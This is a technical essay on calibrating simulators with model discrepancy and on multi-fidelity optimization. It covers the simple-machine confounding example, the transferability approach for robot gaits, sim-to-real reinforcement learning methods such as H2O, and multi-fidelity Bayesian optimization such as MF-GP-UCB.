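The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Calibration and Sensitivity* describes how to fit the 2001 model. The engineer picks a trial value of θ, runs the simulator on every plan that has a real measurement, and subtracts the outputs from the measurements. The differences should look like a Gaussian process plus noise, so the engineer calculates their probability on that assumption and multiplies it by the prior probability of θ. Repeating this for many trial values gives a probability distribution over θ. To predict reality at a new plan, the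 engineer adds the best guess for δ to the simulator's output and averages over the plausible values of θ.

If the simulator is slow, a Gaussian process fitted to a limited number of its runs replaces it. Kennedy and O'Hagan recommended fitting this substitute jointly with θ and δ. According to the chapter, Liu, Bayarri and Berger later showed that the real measurements can then distort the substitute until it no longer matches the simulator's runs, and they proposed fitting it to those runs alone.

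### The simple machine

Two very different combinations of θ and δ can fit the same measurements. Statisticians call this *confounding*, and the standard illustration is the "simple machine" that Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan published in 2014. The machine turns effort x into work. Its real output is

θx / (1 + x/a), with θ = 0.65 and a = 20,

so it loses more to friction as the effort rises. The simulator leaves out friction and predicts a straight line, θx. The parameter θ has a physical meaning, since it is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, and the task is to recover the value 0.65 from noisy measurements.

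*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) first gives the results of fitting the line without δ to measurements spread over efforts from 0.1 to 4:

| Measurements | Estimate of θ | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 | – |

More data makes the engineer more certain of a wrong value of θ. That value also depends on where the measurements are taken. The estimate is 0.605 with unlimited data between 0.1 and 2, and 0.529 with unlimited data between 2 and 6. No single value of θ makes the line right everywhere, so a simulator fitted to one set of plans is a poor simulator for another.

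Predictions from this fit are biased too. With 91 measurements, the line gives 0.86 at x = 1.5, where the machine produces 0.91. At x = 6, outside the data, it gives 3.43 with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the real output is 3.00.

O'Hagan then adds δ as a Gaussian process with an average of zero and little other prior information. The range of plausible values for θ becomes much wider and no longer narrows around a wrong value as data accumulates, but it still misses 0.65. Interpolated predictions, such as at x = 1.5, are good and improve with more data. At x = 6, more measurements between 0 and 4 don't help, though the interval is wide enough to be acceptable. O'Hagan reports that the predictions get worse at higher efforts.

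For any value of θ, setting δ(x) to the real output minus θx reproduces the real output exactly, which is why θ stays wrong.

| Effort x | Real output | δ needed if θ = 0.57 | δ needed if θ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.049 | −0.031 |
| 2 | 1.182 | 0.042 | −0.118 |
| 4 | 2.167 | −0.113 | −0.433 |

No measurement in this range can distinguish the last two columns, because each adds up to the same real output. The choice between them therefore depends on the prior. A Gaussian process centred on zero makes small values of δ more probable than large ones, so it favours θ = 0.57, where δ is smaller overall. The true value of θ requires a δ that is negative throughout and keeps growing in size, which is unlikely under this prior.

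Wilkinson, in *Uncertainty quantification*, uses the same machine to argue that adding a Gaussian process is "an appealing, but flawed, idea", because it can correct predictions without correcting the estimate of θ. With most statistical models, enough data eventually outweighs the prior, but here it never does. Wilkinson adds that a prior over whole functions is too complex for anyone to understand fully.

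The informative version uses what an engineer might know about friction. O'Hagan requires δ to be zero at zero effort, with zero slope there, and to slope downwards at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The true δ meets all four conditions. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reruns the example and finds that the estimate of θ is good under these conditions, but argues that engineers rarely have such strong information about the slope of an unknown error.

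Interpolation hardly needs this extra information, since the data already determine the sum of the line and δ. The four conditions are not enough for extrapolation, because they all concern efforts of 1.5 or less, and the true δ at x = 6 is −0.9. O'Hagan concludes that reliable extrapolation also requires good prior knowledge of δ outside the range of the data, and calls this "seriously challenging".

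### Replies to the confounding problem

One reply is to define θ as the value that makes the simulator fit best, rather than as its physical value. Tuo and Wu's *L₂ calibration* uses the value that minimizes the average squared difference between simulator and reality over a chosen range of plans. That value is usually unique, so it can be found with enough data. *Physical Parameter Calibration* calculates a value of 0.566 for the simple machine with efforts from 0.2 to 4.

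*Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models* (Plumlee, 2017) builds the same idea into the prior on δ. It allows only functions δ that are *orthogonal* to the simulator's response to θ, so that any part of the mismatch that changing θ could have produced counts towards θ and not δ. For the simple machine, raising θ by a small amount raises the output in proportion to x, so x × δ(x) must integrate to zero over the chosen range. Exactly one value of θ is then compatible with the real curve, and it is again the best-fitting one. *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same constraint.

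This removes the ambiguity, but the answer may have little physical meaning. Plumlee gives the example of a ball falling through air and a simulator that leaves out air resistance. The true acceleration due to gravity is 10 in the example's units, but over the first unit of time the simulator matches the ball's motion more closely with a gravity of 6 and a slightly wrong starting speed than with the true values. Plumlee accepts this and treats the parameter as partly a product of the simulator and the chosen measure of fit.

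Other researchers still want the physical value of θ, and they supply extra information to get it. *Physical Parameter Calibration* splits the mismatch into a part that would remain at the true θ and a part that comes from using the wrong θ, then fixes the average of the first part over some range of plans. For the simple machine, assuming that this average is zero between 0.2 and 4 gives θ ≈ 0.57. Narrowing the range to between 0.2 and 1, where friction matters less, gives about 0.63. The method recovers the true value of 0.65 exactly when given the correct average over the full range, −0.16, but the measurements can't provide that average.

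This method assumes that the second part of the mismatch grows in proportion to the error in θ. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, add a term for cases where it does not. They used the extended method to predict how multilayer mirrors for the extreme ultraviolet machines that print computer chips respond to temperatures far above those in the training data. Their predictions were much more accurate than those of existing calibration methods. The extended method still needs a value for the average mismatch, which is zero by default, so I expect it to extrapolate well only where that value is roughly right.

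Myhill, Martinez and Russcher (2026), in *Shrinkage-Constrained Functional Calibration for Complex Computer Models*, let the calibration parameters vary with the input but pull them towards existing best estimates. A δ with orthogonality constraints then accounts for the remaining mismatch. This is sensible when the existing estimates are good. If an engineer has independent evidence that the machine's efficiency is near 0.65, pulling θ towards that value makes δ, rather than θ, account for the friction.

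Some engineers avoid joint estimation. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, calibrates the simulator without δ and then fits a separate model to the remaining differences. This is simple and can predict well near the data, but the calibration adjusts θ to offset as much of the simulator's error as possible. Another option, which Smyl recommends, is to measure more than one output, because a wrong θ and a wrong equation may affect different outputs in different ways.

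Wilkinson also discusses *history matching*, which discards values of θ for which the simulator's prediction is more than three standard deviations from the measurement, and keeps all the others rather than picking one. Wilkinson says it seems to work better than standard methods when the simulator is wrong, though the evidence is anecdotal. One possible reason is that engineers choose which outputs to compare, and can leave out those the simulator is known to get wrong.

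*A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) reports that researchers still widely consider the 2001 model the gold standard for interpolation, which here means prediction among tested plans. The review also describes serious drawbacks in using the model to estimate θ.

### Plans far from the data

Finding the true θ can make predictions far from the data worse. For the simple machine, the real output at x = 10 is 4.3. If δ has returned to zero by then, the simulator predicts 5.7 with θ = 0.57 and 6.5 with the true value of 0.65. The wrong θ compensates for some of the friction. With the true θ, only δ can account for friction, and δ is zero at that distance. A better θ therefore improves extrapolation only if δ also has roughly the right shape outside the data.

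The same thing could happen with a walking robot. Suppose the simulator leaves out the drop in battery voltage under load, and the roboticist calibrates motor strength on ordinary trots. The calibration makes the simulated motor slightly too weak, to compensate for the average voltage drop during a trot. A gait that demands far more torque causes a much larger drop, so the simulator overestimates how well that gait would work. The calibrated simulator may match every tested trot and still have this exploitable error.

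O'Hagan's second example shows how this can affect an optimizer. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator gives the temperature at time t as θ₁ × t × exp(−θ₂t), while the real temperature is 10t / (1 + t²/10)^1.5, which peaks at 12.2 when t = 2.24. O'Hagan fitted the simulator, without δ, to 91 measurements from each of three time ranges. Suppose the plan is when to take the object out, and hotter is better. The last column follows from the formula for the real temperature.

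| Times with data | Best time according to the simulator | Predicted temperature | Real temperature at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 5.00 | 19.4 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 3.61 | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 2.52 | 11.9 | 12.1 |

With data only up to t = 1, the optimizer picks a time five times later than any measurement. The predicted value there is 19.4, but the actual value is 7.6, and the regret is 4.6. With data up to t = 4, which covers the real peak, the regret falls to about 0.1.

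Adding a zero-centred δ would not reliably prevent the first mistake. Unless its length scale were long, the best guess for δ at t = 5 would be close to zero, and the prediction would come almost entirely from the calibrated simulator. The prediction's standard deviation would be larger, so an optimizer that took it into account might choose an earlier time. An optimizer that maximized only the mean prediction would still tend to choose a time at which δ provided no useful correction.

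## Penalizing plans on which the models disagree

An engineer who predicts δ uses it to correct the cheap model's score. Another option is to penalize a plan when the two models disagree about it, so that the search avoids such plans regardless of which model is right.

### Penalties, limits and trade-offs

The simplest method subtracts a multiple of the gap:

penalized score = L(x) − λ × |L(x) − H(x)|.

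The weight λ sets how many points a plan loses for each point of disagreement. With λ = 1, plans A, B and C get 7.5, 5 and 10.5. The search no longer picks B, the foot-shaking gait, but it picks C, which drains the battery and has a true score of 3. No other weight makes the search pick A, because the models disagree equally on A and C, so C stays three points ahead. The search picks B when λ is below about 0.15 and C when it is higher.

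With λ = 1, these penalized scores equal the expensive model's scores, because subtracting the whole gap from L leaves H whenever L is higher. Other weights amount to assumptions about how the models' errors are related. For the gait that scored 8 in the cheap model and 5 in the expensive one, the best guess of the true score corresponds to a weight of 0.69 if the errors are uncorrelated, 1 if their correlation r is 2/3, and 1.64 if r is 0.9. Richardson extrapolation with a second-order method and a halved mesh spacing corresponds to a weight of 4/3.

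The absolute value matters when the cheap model's score, L, is lower than the expensive model's score, H. If L is 6 and H is 9, the formula with λ = 1 gives 3, which is lower than either model's score. An engineer who worries only about exploits can drop the absolute value and penalize L − H, which raises the result to 9.

The search can instead limit the gap, maximizing L(x) over only those plans whose gap is below some threshold. A very high score then cannot compensate for a large gap. However, a constant bias can push every plan over the threshold, whereas with a penalty it lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

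The engineer can also treat score and agreement as two objectives. The search then keeps every plan that no other plan matches or beats on both, and the engineer chooses among those. This helps when nobody knows the right weight, and it can find plans that no weight would select. Suppose three gaits score 12, 9.5 and 8 and have gaps of 6, 4 and 0. The search keeps the middle one, and a gap limit of 5 would select it, but no value of λ ranks it first. Among plans A, B and C, the search keeps only B and C. Plan A has the same gap as C and a lower score, so the engineer never sees it, even though it is the best plan in reality.

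All of these methods need a value for the gap for every plan the search considers, so in practice the search predicts the gap with a discrepancy model like Kennedy and O'Hagan's or a simpler regression.

### The transferability approach

The roboticists Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux developed a method of this kind in which the expensive model is a trial on the real robot. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret et al., 2013) explains it with a small four-legged robot. Each of the robot's eight motors follows a sine wave that repeats once a second, and two numbers between 0 and 1 define a gait. One shifts the angles around which the legs swing, and the other sets how far they swing. A gait's score is the distance the robot covers in ten seconds.

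The team first optimized gaits in simulation alone. The best gait from each of ten runs covered 1,294 mm on average in the simulator. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. Mouret and colleagues blame the gap on crude modelling of slipping feet and on gaits so unstable that small inaccuracies change the outcome.

With only two parameters, they could map every possible gait. They ran 5,500 trials in simulation and 5,500 on the robot, and interpolated between the robot trials. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real map is noisier but seems to have only one. The high-scoring regions of the two maps overlap in a small area around a single peak, and gaits in one corner score very well in simulation and very badly on the robot. But many gaits within the overlap cover more than 900 mm in both, which is comparable to hand-tuned gaits. The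 simulator was accurate enough for those gaits, and the remaining problem was how to keep the search among them.

Most robots have too many possible gaits to map, so the *transferability approach* uses a few real trials to learn where the simulator is accurate. The search keeps a population of 40 gaits and runs each one in the simulator. Every 20 generations, the team takes the gait that differs most from the others and runs it on the robot. The mismatch for that gait is the difference between the real and simulated paths of the robot's centre. A regression then predicts the mismatch for the other gaits from three features of their simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.

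NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives, searches for gaits with a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch. After 200 generations, the user sets a limit on the predicted mismatch and takes the highest-scoring gait within it.

Predicting from simulated behaviour has a practical advantage over predicting from the gait's parameters. Mouret and colleagues note that simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. Many parameter settings might cause this, but a single threshold on body height would detect the bounce in every case.

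Their regression predicts a gait's mismatch by averaging the mismatches of the tested gaits, giving more weight to those that behave similarly. If one tested gait has a mismatch of 2 at a distance of 1, and another has a mismatch of 8 at a distance of 3, weighting by the inverse square of distance gives a prediction of 2.6. This is easy to compute, but the prediction can never exceed the largest mismatch measured so far. If the team has not yet tested an exploit, the method predicts that every gait will transfer about as well as the tested ones. Testing the most unusual gait each time makes this failure less likely.

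Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, give the result. The chosen gait covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality, after 11 trials on the robot. (They also report 200,000 simulated evaluations, while 40 gaits over 200 generations would make only 8,000, so the two accounts may describe slightly different setups.)

The team compared this with four alternatives, running each treatment at least ten times:

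- optimizing directly on the robot, with 20 real trials
- optimizing in simulation and transferring the result
- doing the same, then adjusting the gait in ten steps of local search on the robot
- fitting a model of the real score to a few real trials, using either the same kind of averaging or Kriging.

The transferability approach found the best real gaits, and the differences were statistically significant. Local search clearly improved on plain transfer but did much worse than the transferability approach. Fitting models of the real score also worked better than plain transfer, but was not significantly better than optimizing directly on the robot. A second experiment, with a wheeled robot in a T-shaped maze, gave similar results.

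### Is mismatch easier to learn than performance?

Mouret and colleagues give two reasons for using scarce real trials to learn the mismatch rather than performance, which is what the roboticist cares about. One is that any model of performance built from a few trials will be imperfect, so the search will exploit its errors too. This is true, but it applies equally to a model of the mismatch, which is also built from a few trials.

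Their other, stronger reason is that a simulator's failures may be easier to predict than a robot's performance. Using a description of a gait to predict how far a robot will walk amounts to building a simulator, and a regression is unlikely to learn the laws of motion from ten trials. Predicting when the existing simulator will fail may need only a simple rule, such as "gaits above a certain frequency don't transfer", because the simulator already supplies the physics. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method relies on a similar idea, that δ is simpler than H.

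The experiment supports using the simulator together with real trials, since the models fitted to real trials alone did worse. It doesn't show that avoiding mismatch is better than correcting for it, because none of the four alternatives added a predicted difference to the simulated score, as a discrepancy regression would.

A correction raises the score of a gait that works better in reality than in simulation, whereas a mismatch penalty counts against that gait just as it does against an exploit. The method did not find the best gaits on the real robot, which covered about 1,500 mm, so its regret was about 0.4 m, compared with 1.1 m for optimizing in simulation alone. Mouret and colleagues expected such a loss because the best real gaits are probably finely tuned and hard to simulate.

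That seems a reasonable trade-off when real trials are slow and a bad gait can break the robot. Roboticists have since used the method on two-legged and six-legged machines, with at most 25 real trials each. Cully and Mouret extended it to evolve several hundred gaits at once for a six-legged robot, so that it could walk in any direction. Their search compares each gait's predicted mismatch with those of gaits that take the robot to nearby places. A mismatch that affects all of these gaits equally doesn't change their order, so this version avoids the problem that a constant bias causes for limits. *20 Years of Reality Gap* argues that future simulators should provide a confidence estimate with each score, so that a search can avoid badly simulated behaviour.

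### Comparing scores or trajectories

Mouret and colleagues mapped the mismatch in two ways, using the difference in distance covered and the whole path of the robot's centre. On both maps, the mismatch was high in the misleading corner and low in much of the region where simulation and reality agree. The choice of measure could matter more for other robots, because two models can give the same score while predicting different behaviour.

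Suppose a cheap model exaggerates the grip of the feet, which adds 20 cm to a gait's distance, and understates the strength of the motors, which takes 20 cm away. An expensive model without either fault predicts the same distance, so the gap is zero. But a similar gait that relies more on grip and less on strength will get too high a score from the cheap model, and a search can move towards it. Comparing the robot's paths in the two models would probably reveal the problem sooner, since the two errors are unlikely to cancel at every moment.

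When the score is distance covered, requiring the paths to agree is stricter than requiring the scores to agree. If both runs start at the same point and end within 10 cm of each other, their distances can differ by at most 10 cm. But two runs that each go a metre in opposite directions from that point have the same score and end two metres apart.

A stricter test also rejects more good plans. If the real robot sets off half a second late and then follows the simulated path, it is in the wrong place at every moment but covers almost the same distance. A small error in heading, which may not matter for the task, adds up over a long walk. Mouret and colleagues conclude that the best measure depends heavily on the task and the simulator. For a legged robot, they suggest one could also compare joint angles or the moments when each foot touches the ground.

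When both models are simulators, comparing their trajectories does not reveal errors they share. Two simulators that leave out the battery would predict the same leg motion for plan C throughout. If the expensive score in the three-plan example came from the real robot, the penalized scores with λ = 1 would be 7, 4.5 and 3, and the search would pick A.

### Penalizing individual steps

Comparing whole runs gives one number, from which we can't tell which moment caused the trouble. Reinforcement learning allows a finer comparison because a run consists of many *transitions*. In each one, the robot takes an action a in state s and ends up in a next state s′. A method can penalize only the transitions that look wrong.

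Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, do this by changing the reward. They train a policy in simulation and add a correction to the reward for each transition:

Δr = log p_real(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a).

If the next state has the same probability in the simulator and the real system, the correction is zero. If its probability is 50% in the simulator and 0.5% in the real system, the correction is log 0.01, or −4.6. The formula comes from looking for a policy whose simulated runs earn high rewards and would also be likely in reality. The average correction over the simulator's predictions for a given state and action is never positive. It equals minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

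Nobody knows these probabilities for a real robot, so the method estimates the correction with two classifiers. Both estimate the probability that a transition came from the real system rather than the simulator, but the first takes s, a and s′ as input and the second takes only s and a. The correction is the first classifier's log-odds minus the second's. For example, if the second classifier gives 50% and the first gives 10%, the correction is log(1/9) = −2.2. If both give 10%, perhaps because the real robot rarely visits that state, the correction is zero. The second classifier thus keeps the method from penalizing a state merely for being rare in the real data, and performance dropped considerably when the team removed it.

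In one of their tests, a search moved towards disagreement between the models. A robot arm had a joint that worked in the "simulator" but was broken in the "real" environment, which was also simulated. For the first 100,000 training steps, the team recorded the correction but did not add it to the reward. The correction fell steadily as the policy learned to use the joint. Once the team added it to the reward, it rose again and was close to zero after about a million steps.

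In three of four tasks of this kind, the method matched or beat training directly on the "real" version, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience there. Eysenbach and colleagues name the transferability approach as a forerunner based on a similar intuition. They add a guarantee that the resulting policy is close to the best one in reality, provided that the best real policy earns a similar reward in the simulator. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the simulator badly misjudges the best real plan, and the transferability approach also loses performance in those cases.

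The guarantee also assumes that anything that can happen in reality can happen in the simulator. If this assumption fails, the correction can miss rare failures. Suppose that a foot slips 10% of the time in reality and never in simulation. The slip never occurs during training, so the only penalty is log 0.9 ≈ −0.1, on transitions where the foot holds. A fall that would lose the real robot far more reward than that would hardly affect training.

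### H2O and H2O+

*When to Trust Your Simulator* (Niu, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents H2O, a method that learns from a simulator and a fixed set of real data, without new trials. H2O estimates the *value* of each state and action, which is the total reward expected from that point on under the policy. It uses the same pair of classifiers in two ways.

The method lowers the estimated values of simulated states and actions where the simulator's predictions differ most from reality, and raises those of states and actions in the real data. When it updates its value estimates, it also multiplies the squared error from each simulated transition by p_real / p_sim, the transition's probability in reality divided by its probability in the simulator. A transition that is a hundred times less likely in reality than in the simulator therefore gets a hundredth of the weight.

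The value penalty works roughly like a change to the reward. For a given state and action, let ω be its share of the total disagreement, d_real its share of the real data and d_sim its share of the policy's simulated experience. The change is about

−β × (ω − d_real) / (d_real + d_sim),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. It lowers the reward where disagreement is large or real data are scarce, and raises it where the data are plentiful and the simulator is accurate. Because ω is a share, it measures relative disagreement. A simulator that is equally wrong everywhere gets the same ω as one that is almost right everywhere.

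H2O measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from simulator to reality, which has the weakness with rare failures described above. *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (2025) gives the divergence in the opposite direction when it describes H2O. In that direction, the divergence would be infinite for the slipping foot, because the simulator assigns zero probability to an outcome that really happens.

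Niu and colleagues tested H2O on a simulated running robot whose "simulator" had doubled gravity, reduced friction or noisy joints. H2O had the highest average score in six of nine combinations of fault and dataset, and Eysenbach and colleagues' method had the highest in the other three. They then removed parts of H2O in the test with doubled gravity:

| Version of H2O | Average score |
|---|---|
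| Complete | 6,813 |
| Same penalty strength for all simulated data | 6,675 |
| No value penalty | 6,501 |
| No reweighting | 4,721 |
| Neither | 5,290 |

Targeting the penalty at disagreement added only 138 points, less than the variation between runs. Reweighting made a much larger difference, and using the penalty without reweighting did worse than using neither. These results come from one task, but they suggest that most of H2O's benefit came from learning less from implausible transitions rather than from steering the policy away from them.

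Its successor, *H2O+*, fits that reading. Niu, Ji and colleagues (2023) dropped the explicit penalty, which they considered too cautious and hard to estimate, and kept the reweighting. H2O+ scored higher than H2O on average in all three groups of tasks. In the group with a simulated two-legged walker, H2O+ averaged 3,596, H2O averaged 2,738, and a method that used only the real data averaged 3,390.

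In the same tests, the reward correction worked very well when the simulator was slightly wrong and failed when it was badly wrong. When the simulated torso was four times too long, the correction averaged 45 on one dataset, compared with more than 6,000 for H2O and H2O+. One likely reason is that the policy learns to avoid transitions that look unreal, which in this case included most of the useful ones.

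Both teams also tested on real two-wheeled balancing robots. In the first study, with 100,000 recorded transitions, H2O kept the robot steady and followed the target speed closely, while policies trained only in simulation let it fall almost at once. In the later study, with a 12 kg robot on a carpet and about 17,000 transitions, the robot fell within three seconds under H2O but stayed up for more than 30 seconds under H2O+.

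*Improving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Simulators* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the opposite rule. Its method, ORIS, gives simulated data less weight in states that the real data cover, where the two might conflict, and more weight in states that the real data lack. With doubled gravity, ORIS averaged 74.5 on a standard scale across 12 datasets, against 33.6 for H2O. Giving the simulator the most weight where it hasn't been checked seems to invite exploits, but ORIS limits how far the policy can wander by starting simulated runs from states like those in the real data and keeping them to a set length. Doubled gravity also affects every motion, unlike the local kind of fault that a foot-shaking gait exploits, so this test provides little evidence about whether the rule would be safe with such a fault.

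*ODRL* (Lyu, Xu et al., 2024) compared many of these methods on the same tasks, using a second simulator in place of reality. No method was best on every task. An ordinary algorithm trained on data from both simulators, with no penalty or reweighting, often did well. A policy's score in the training simulator did not reliably predict its score in the other one.

### A penalty that stopped a robot from walking

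A penalty can also create a new way to get a high score without doing the task. One example is the learned simulator of the ANYmal robot that Singh audited in November 2026. Its network has five output heads that each predict the robot's next state, and the code that trains policies subtracts the spread of these predictions from the reward at every step.

Penalizing disagreement can work. The simulator's developers have transferred policies to a real robot, and Singh got walking policies from the released version, though they often fell. Singh then trained new five-headed simulators from scratch with the same penalty weight. In the one trained on six million transitions, the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one during training. The policy had learned to end each episode immediately because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward for walking.

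A large enough penalty can make ending the episode early score better than walking. Suppose that walking earns 1 point per step and that the penalty weight is 1. If the heads disagree by 0.46, each step earns a net 0.54 points, and 100 steps earn 54. If they disagree by 1.5, each step loses 0.5 points, so walking for 100 steps loses 50, while ending the episode after one step loses only 0.5. In the released simulator, the heads disagreed by 0.46 on average while a trusted policy walked in it, and in Singh's simulators they disagreed by between 1.08 and 2.04.

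Eysenbach and colleagues saw the opposite behaviour in a simulated humanoid. Their training episodes always lasted 300 steps, but in the "real" version an episode ended when the humanoid fell. The task reward was zero. The correction penalized falling, because a fall that did not end the episode looked unreal, and the humanoid learned to stay upright for nearly the whole episode. It could not avoid later penalties by ending the episode early. Fixing the length of imagined episodes, or penalizing early endings, might have kept Singh's policies from giving up, although neither would have taught them to walk.

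Singh's simulators had other problems. Singh scaled the state measurements differently from the original developers and trained the simulators for only about a tenth of one pass through the data. Better-trained simulators might have disagreed less and produced a walking policy under the same penalty.

Still, even in the released simulator, the heads' disagreement underestimated the size of the error. At 100 steps, their spread ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. To reach 68%, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so a single penalty weight can't be right for both. Fitting a separate multiplier for each number of steps fixed much of this, but the scaled spread still underestimated the largest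 errors.

This disagreement also differs from the gap between fidelity levels, because none of the five heads takes more compute or is more trustworthy than the others. They learned from the same data and share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in what they predict from the same internal summary of the robot's motion. When Singh instead trained five separate networks, their spread was about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps but still far too small.

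## Treating the gap as uncertainty in multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization

A penalty keeps the search away from plans on which the two models probably disagree, even though some of those plans are good. If the budget still allows it, the engineer can instead run the expensive model on such a plan to check its score. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization* automates this decision using an acquisition function that picks a plan and a fidelity level together.

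If a run of the expensive model takes ten times as much compute as a run of the cheap one, the algorithm can get ten cheap scores in place of one expensive score. Whether the ten are more useful depends on how well a cheap score predicts the expensive one, which in turn depends on how uncertain the gap between them is. Do and Zhang (2023), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, recommend the approach whenever the objective is expensive to evaluate and a cheap model exists. That is good advice only if the algorithm can cope with a cheap model that is badly wrong.

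Most of these algorithms treat the expensive model as the truth. Their experiments therefore measure regret as a difference between the expensive model's scores, which leaves out that model's own error.

### A known bound on the gap

Kandasamy, Dasarathy and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-fidelity Gaussian Process Bandit Optimisation*, introduced an algorithm called MF-GP-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". It needs a number ζ such that the two models' scores differ by at most ζ on every plan. With two models, each step works as follows:

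1. Fit one Gaussian process to the cheap scores and a separate one to the expensive scores.
2. Calculate two upper estimates of every plan's expensive score:
   - from the cheap model: best guess + w × standard deviation + ζ
   - from the expensive model: best guess + w × standard deviation.
3. Keep the lower of the two.
4. Select the plan whose remaining upper estimate is highest.
5. If w × the cheap model's standard deviation for that plan is at least a threshold γ, run the cheap model on it. Otherwise, run the expensive model.

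The weight w sets how optimistic the estimates are. Both estimates are very likely to lie above the plan's expensive score, so the lower one is the tighter bound. In the last step, the algorithm uses the expensive model once running the cheap one would add little information. Even a perfectly known cheap score only narrows the expensive score to within ζ on either side.

Suppose the roboticist has run the cheap model once on gaits A, B and C and on a fourth gait, D. The cheap model always returns the same score for the same gait, so the standard deviation of the cheap score is zero for all four. The roboticist has no expensive scores yet, and for simplicity we assume that the gaits' expensive scores are independent of each other.

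| Plan | Cheap model, L | Expensive model, H | Upper estimate, ζ = 1 | Upper estimate, ζ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 7.5 | 9 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 13 | 20 |
| C | 11 | 10.5 | 12 | 19 |
| D | 3 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

With ζ = 1, the algorithm first runs the expensive model on B, whose upper estimate drops from 13 to 5. It then tests C the same way and gets 10.5. No other gait has an upper estimate that high, so the search stays with C. It never tests D, the best gait in the expensive model, and would not have tested it even if D's score in that model were 100.

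The bound of 1 is also wrong for B, whose gap is 7, but this does little harm. B's inflated cheap score led the algorithm to run the expensive model on B, which exposed the exploit. A bound that is too small therefore hides only plans that the cheap model underrates. Exploits still use up the budget, because the algorithm has to make at least one expensive run for each separate group of them.

The smallest bound that is correct for all four gaits is 8. With ζ = 8, the algorithm finds the best gait, but only after running the expensive model on all four, in the order B, C, A, D, so the cheap runs have not saved any expensive ones.

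The same thing happens with more plans. The cheap model can rule out a plan only if its cheap score plus ζ is below the best expensive score. Suppose the cheap scores of 1,000 plans are spread evenly from 0 to 12 and the best expensive score is 11. About 167 plans remain if ζ = 1, and about 750 remain if ζ = 8. Kandasamy and colleagues prove that expensive runs are rare outside a slightly enlarged version of the set of remaining plans. In their simulations, this set covered more of the space of plans as ζ grew. Once the budget is large enough, their method's regret guarantee is at most a constant factor worse than that of the same method without a cheap model.

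Engineers rarely know ζ, so the team starts it at 1% of the range of the initial scores. Whenever an expensive run reveals a gap larger than ζ, the algorithm resets ζ to twice the violation. In the four-gait example, the expensive run on B would raise ζ to at least 12, and the algorithm would go on to test D. But that single exploit would also widen the bound for every plan. If B and C had both had small gaps, ζ would have stayed small and the algorithm would have missed D. It checks gaps only where it runs the expensive model, and after the initial random sample those are mostly plans with high cheap scores.

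MF-GP-UCB still had lower regret than its competitors on all five of the team's standard test functions. One competitor searched the cheap model first and then ran the expensive model on the same plans, starting with those the cheap model scored highest. Its regret barely fell once the expensive runs began, because it was stuck near the cheap model's best plan. In another test, the cheap model was the expensive function with its sign reversed, so the best plans looked worst. MF-GP-UCB at first did worse than searches without a cheap model, but it eventually recovered.

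In *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Lu, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues (2026) argue that a single bound is too cautious when the size of the gap varies between plans. They use Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2000 model but let ρ, the factor that multiplies the low-fidelity score, change linearly with the plan. Their upper estimate is the best guess plus a margin for the uncertainty about ρ and the additive term δ. This margin is narrow near plans with high-fidelity scores and wide elsewhere. For example, suppose ρ is known and two plans both have a best guess of 9, but the standard deviation of δ is 0.5 for the first and 3 for the second. Adding two standard deviations gives upper estimates of 10 and 15, so the algorithm selects the second, less familiar plan.

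Lu and colleagues prove a regret guarantee without assuming a fixed limit on the gap, and report lower regret than existing methods. However, a linear ρ cannot represent a fault that affects one small group of gaits, so δ has to account for exploits such as B.

### A separate bias for each cheap model

Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, also model the gap as a random function, but they start from the expensive model. They assume that

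cheap score of x = expensive score of x + bias(x),

where the expensive score is one Gaussian process and the bias is another, independent of the first. If there are several cheap models, each gets its own bias, so nobody has to rank them by accuracy. (A variant allows correlated biases.) With one cheap model, the bias is simply the gap, L − H.

This is the reverse of Kennedy and O'Hagan's 2000 model, so the cheap scores of similar plans can help expose a local fault.

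The acquisition function assigns a value to every pair of a plan and a model. This value is how much running the plan on the model is expected to raise the highest predicted score of any plan under the expensive model, divided by the compute the run takes. The optimizer selects the pair with the highest value.

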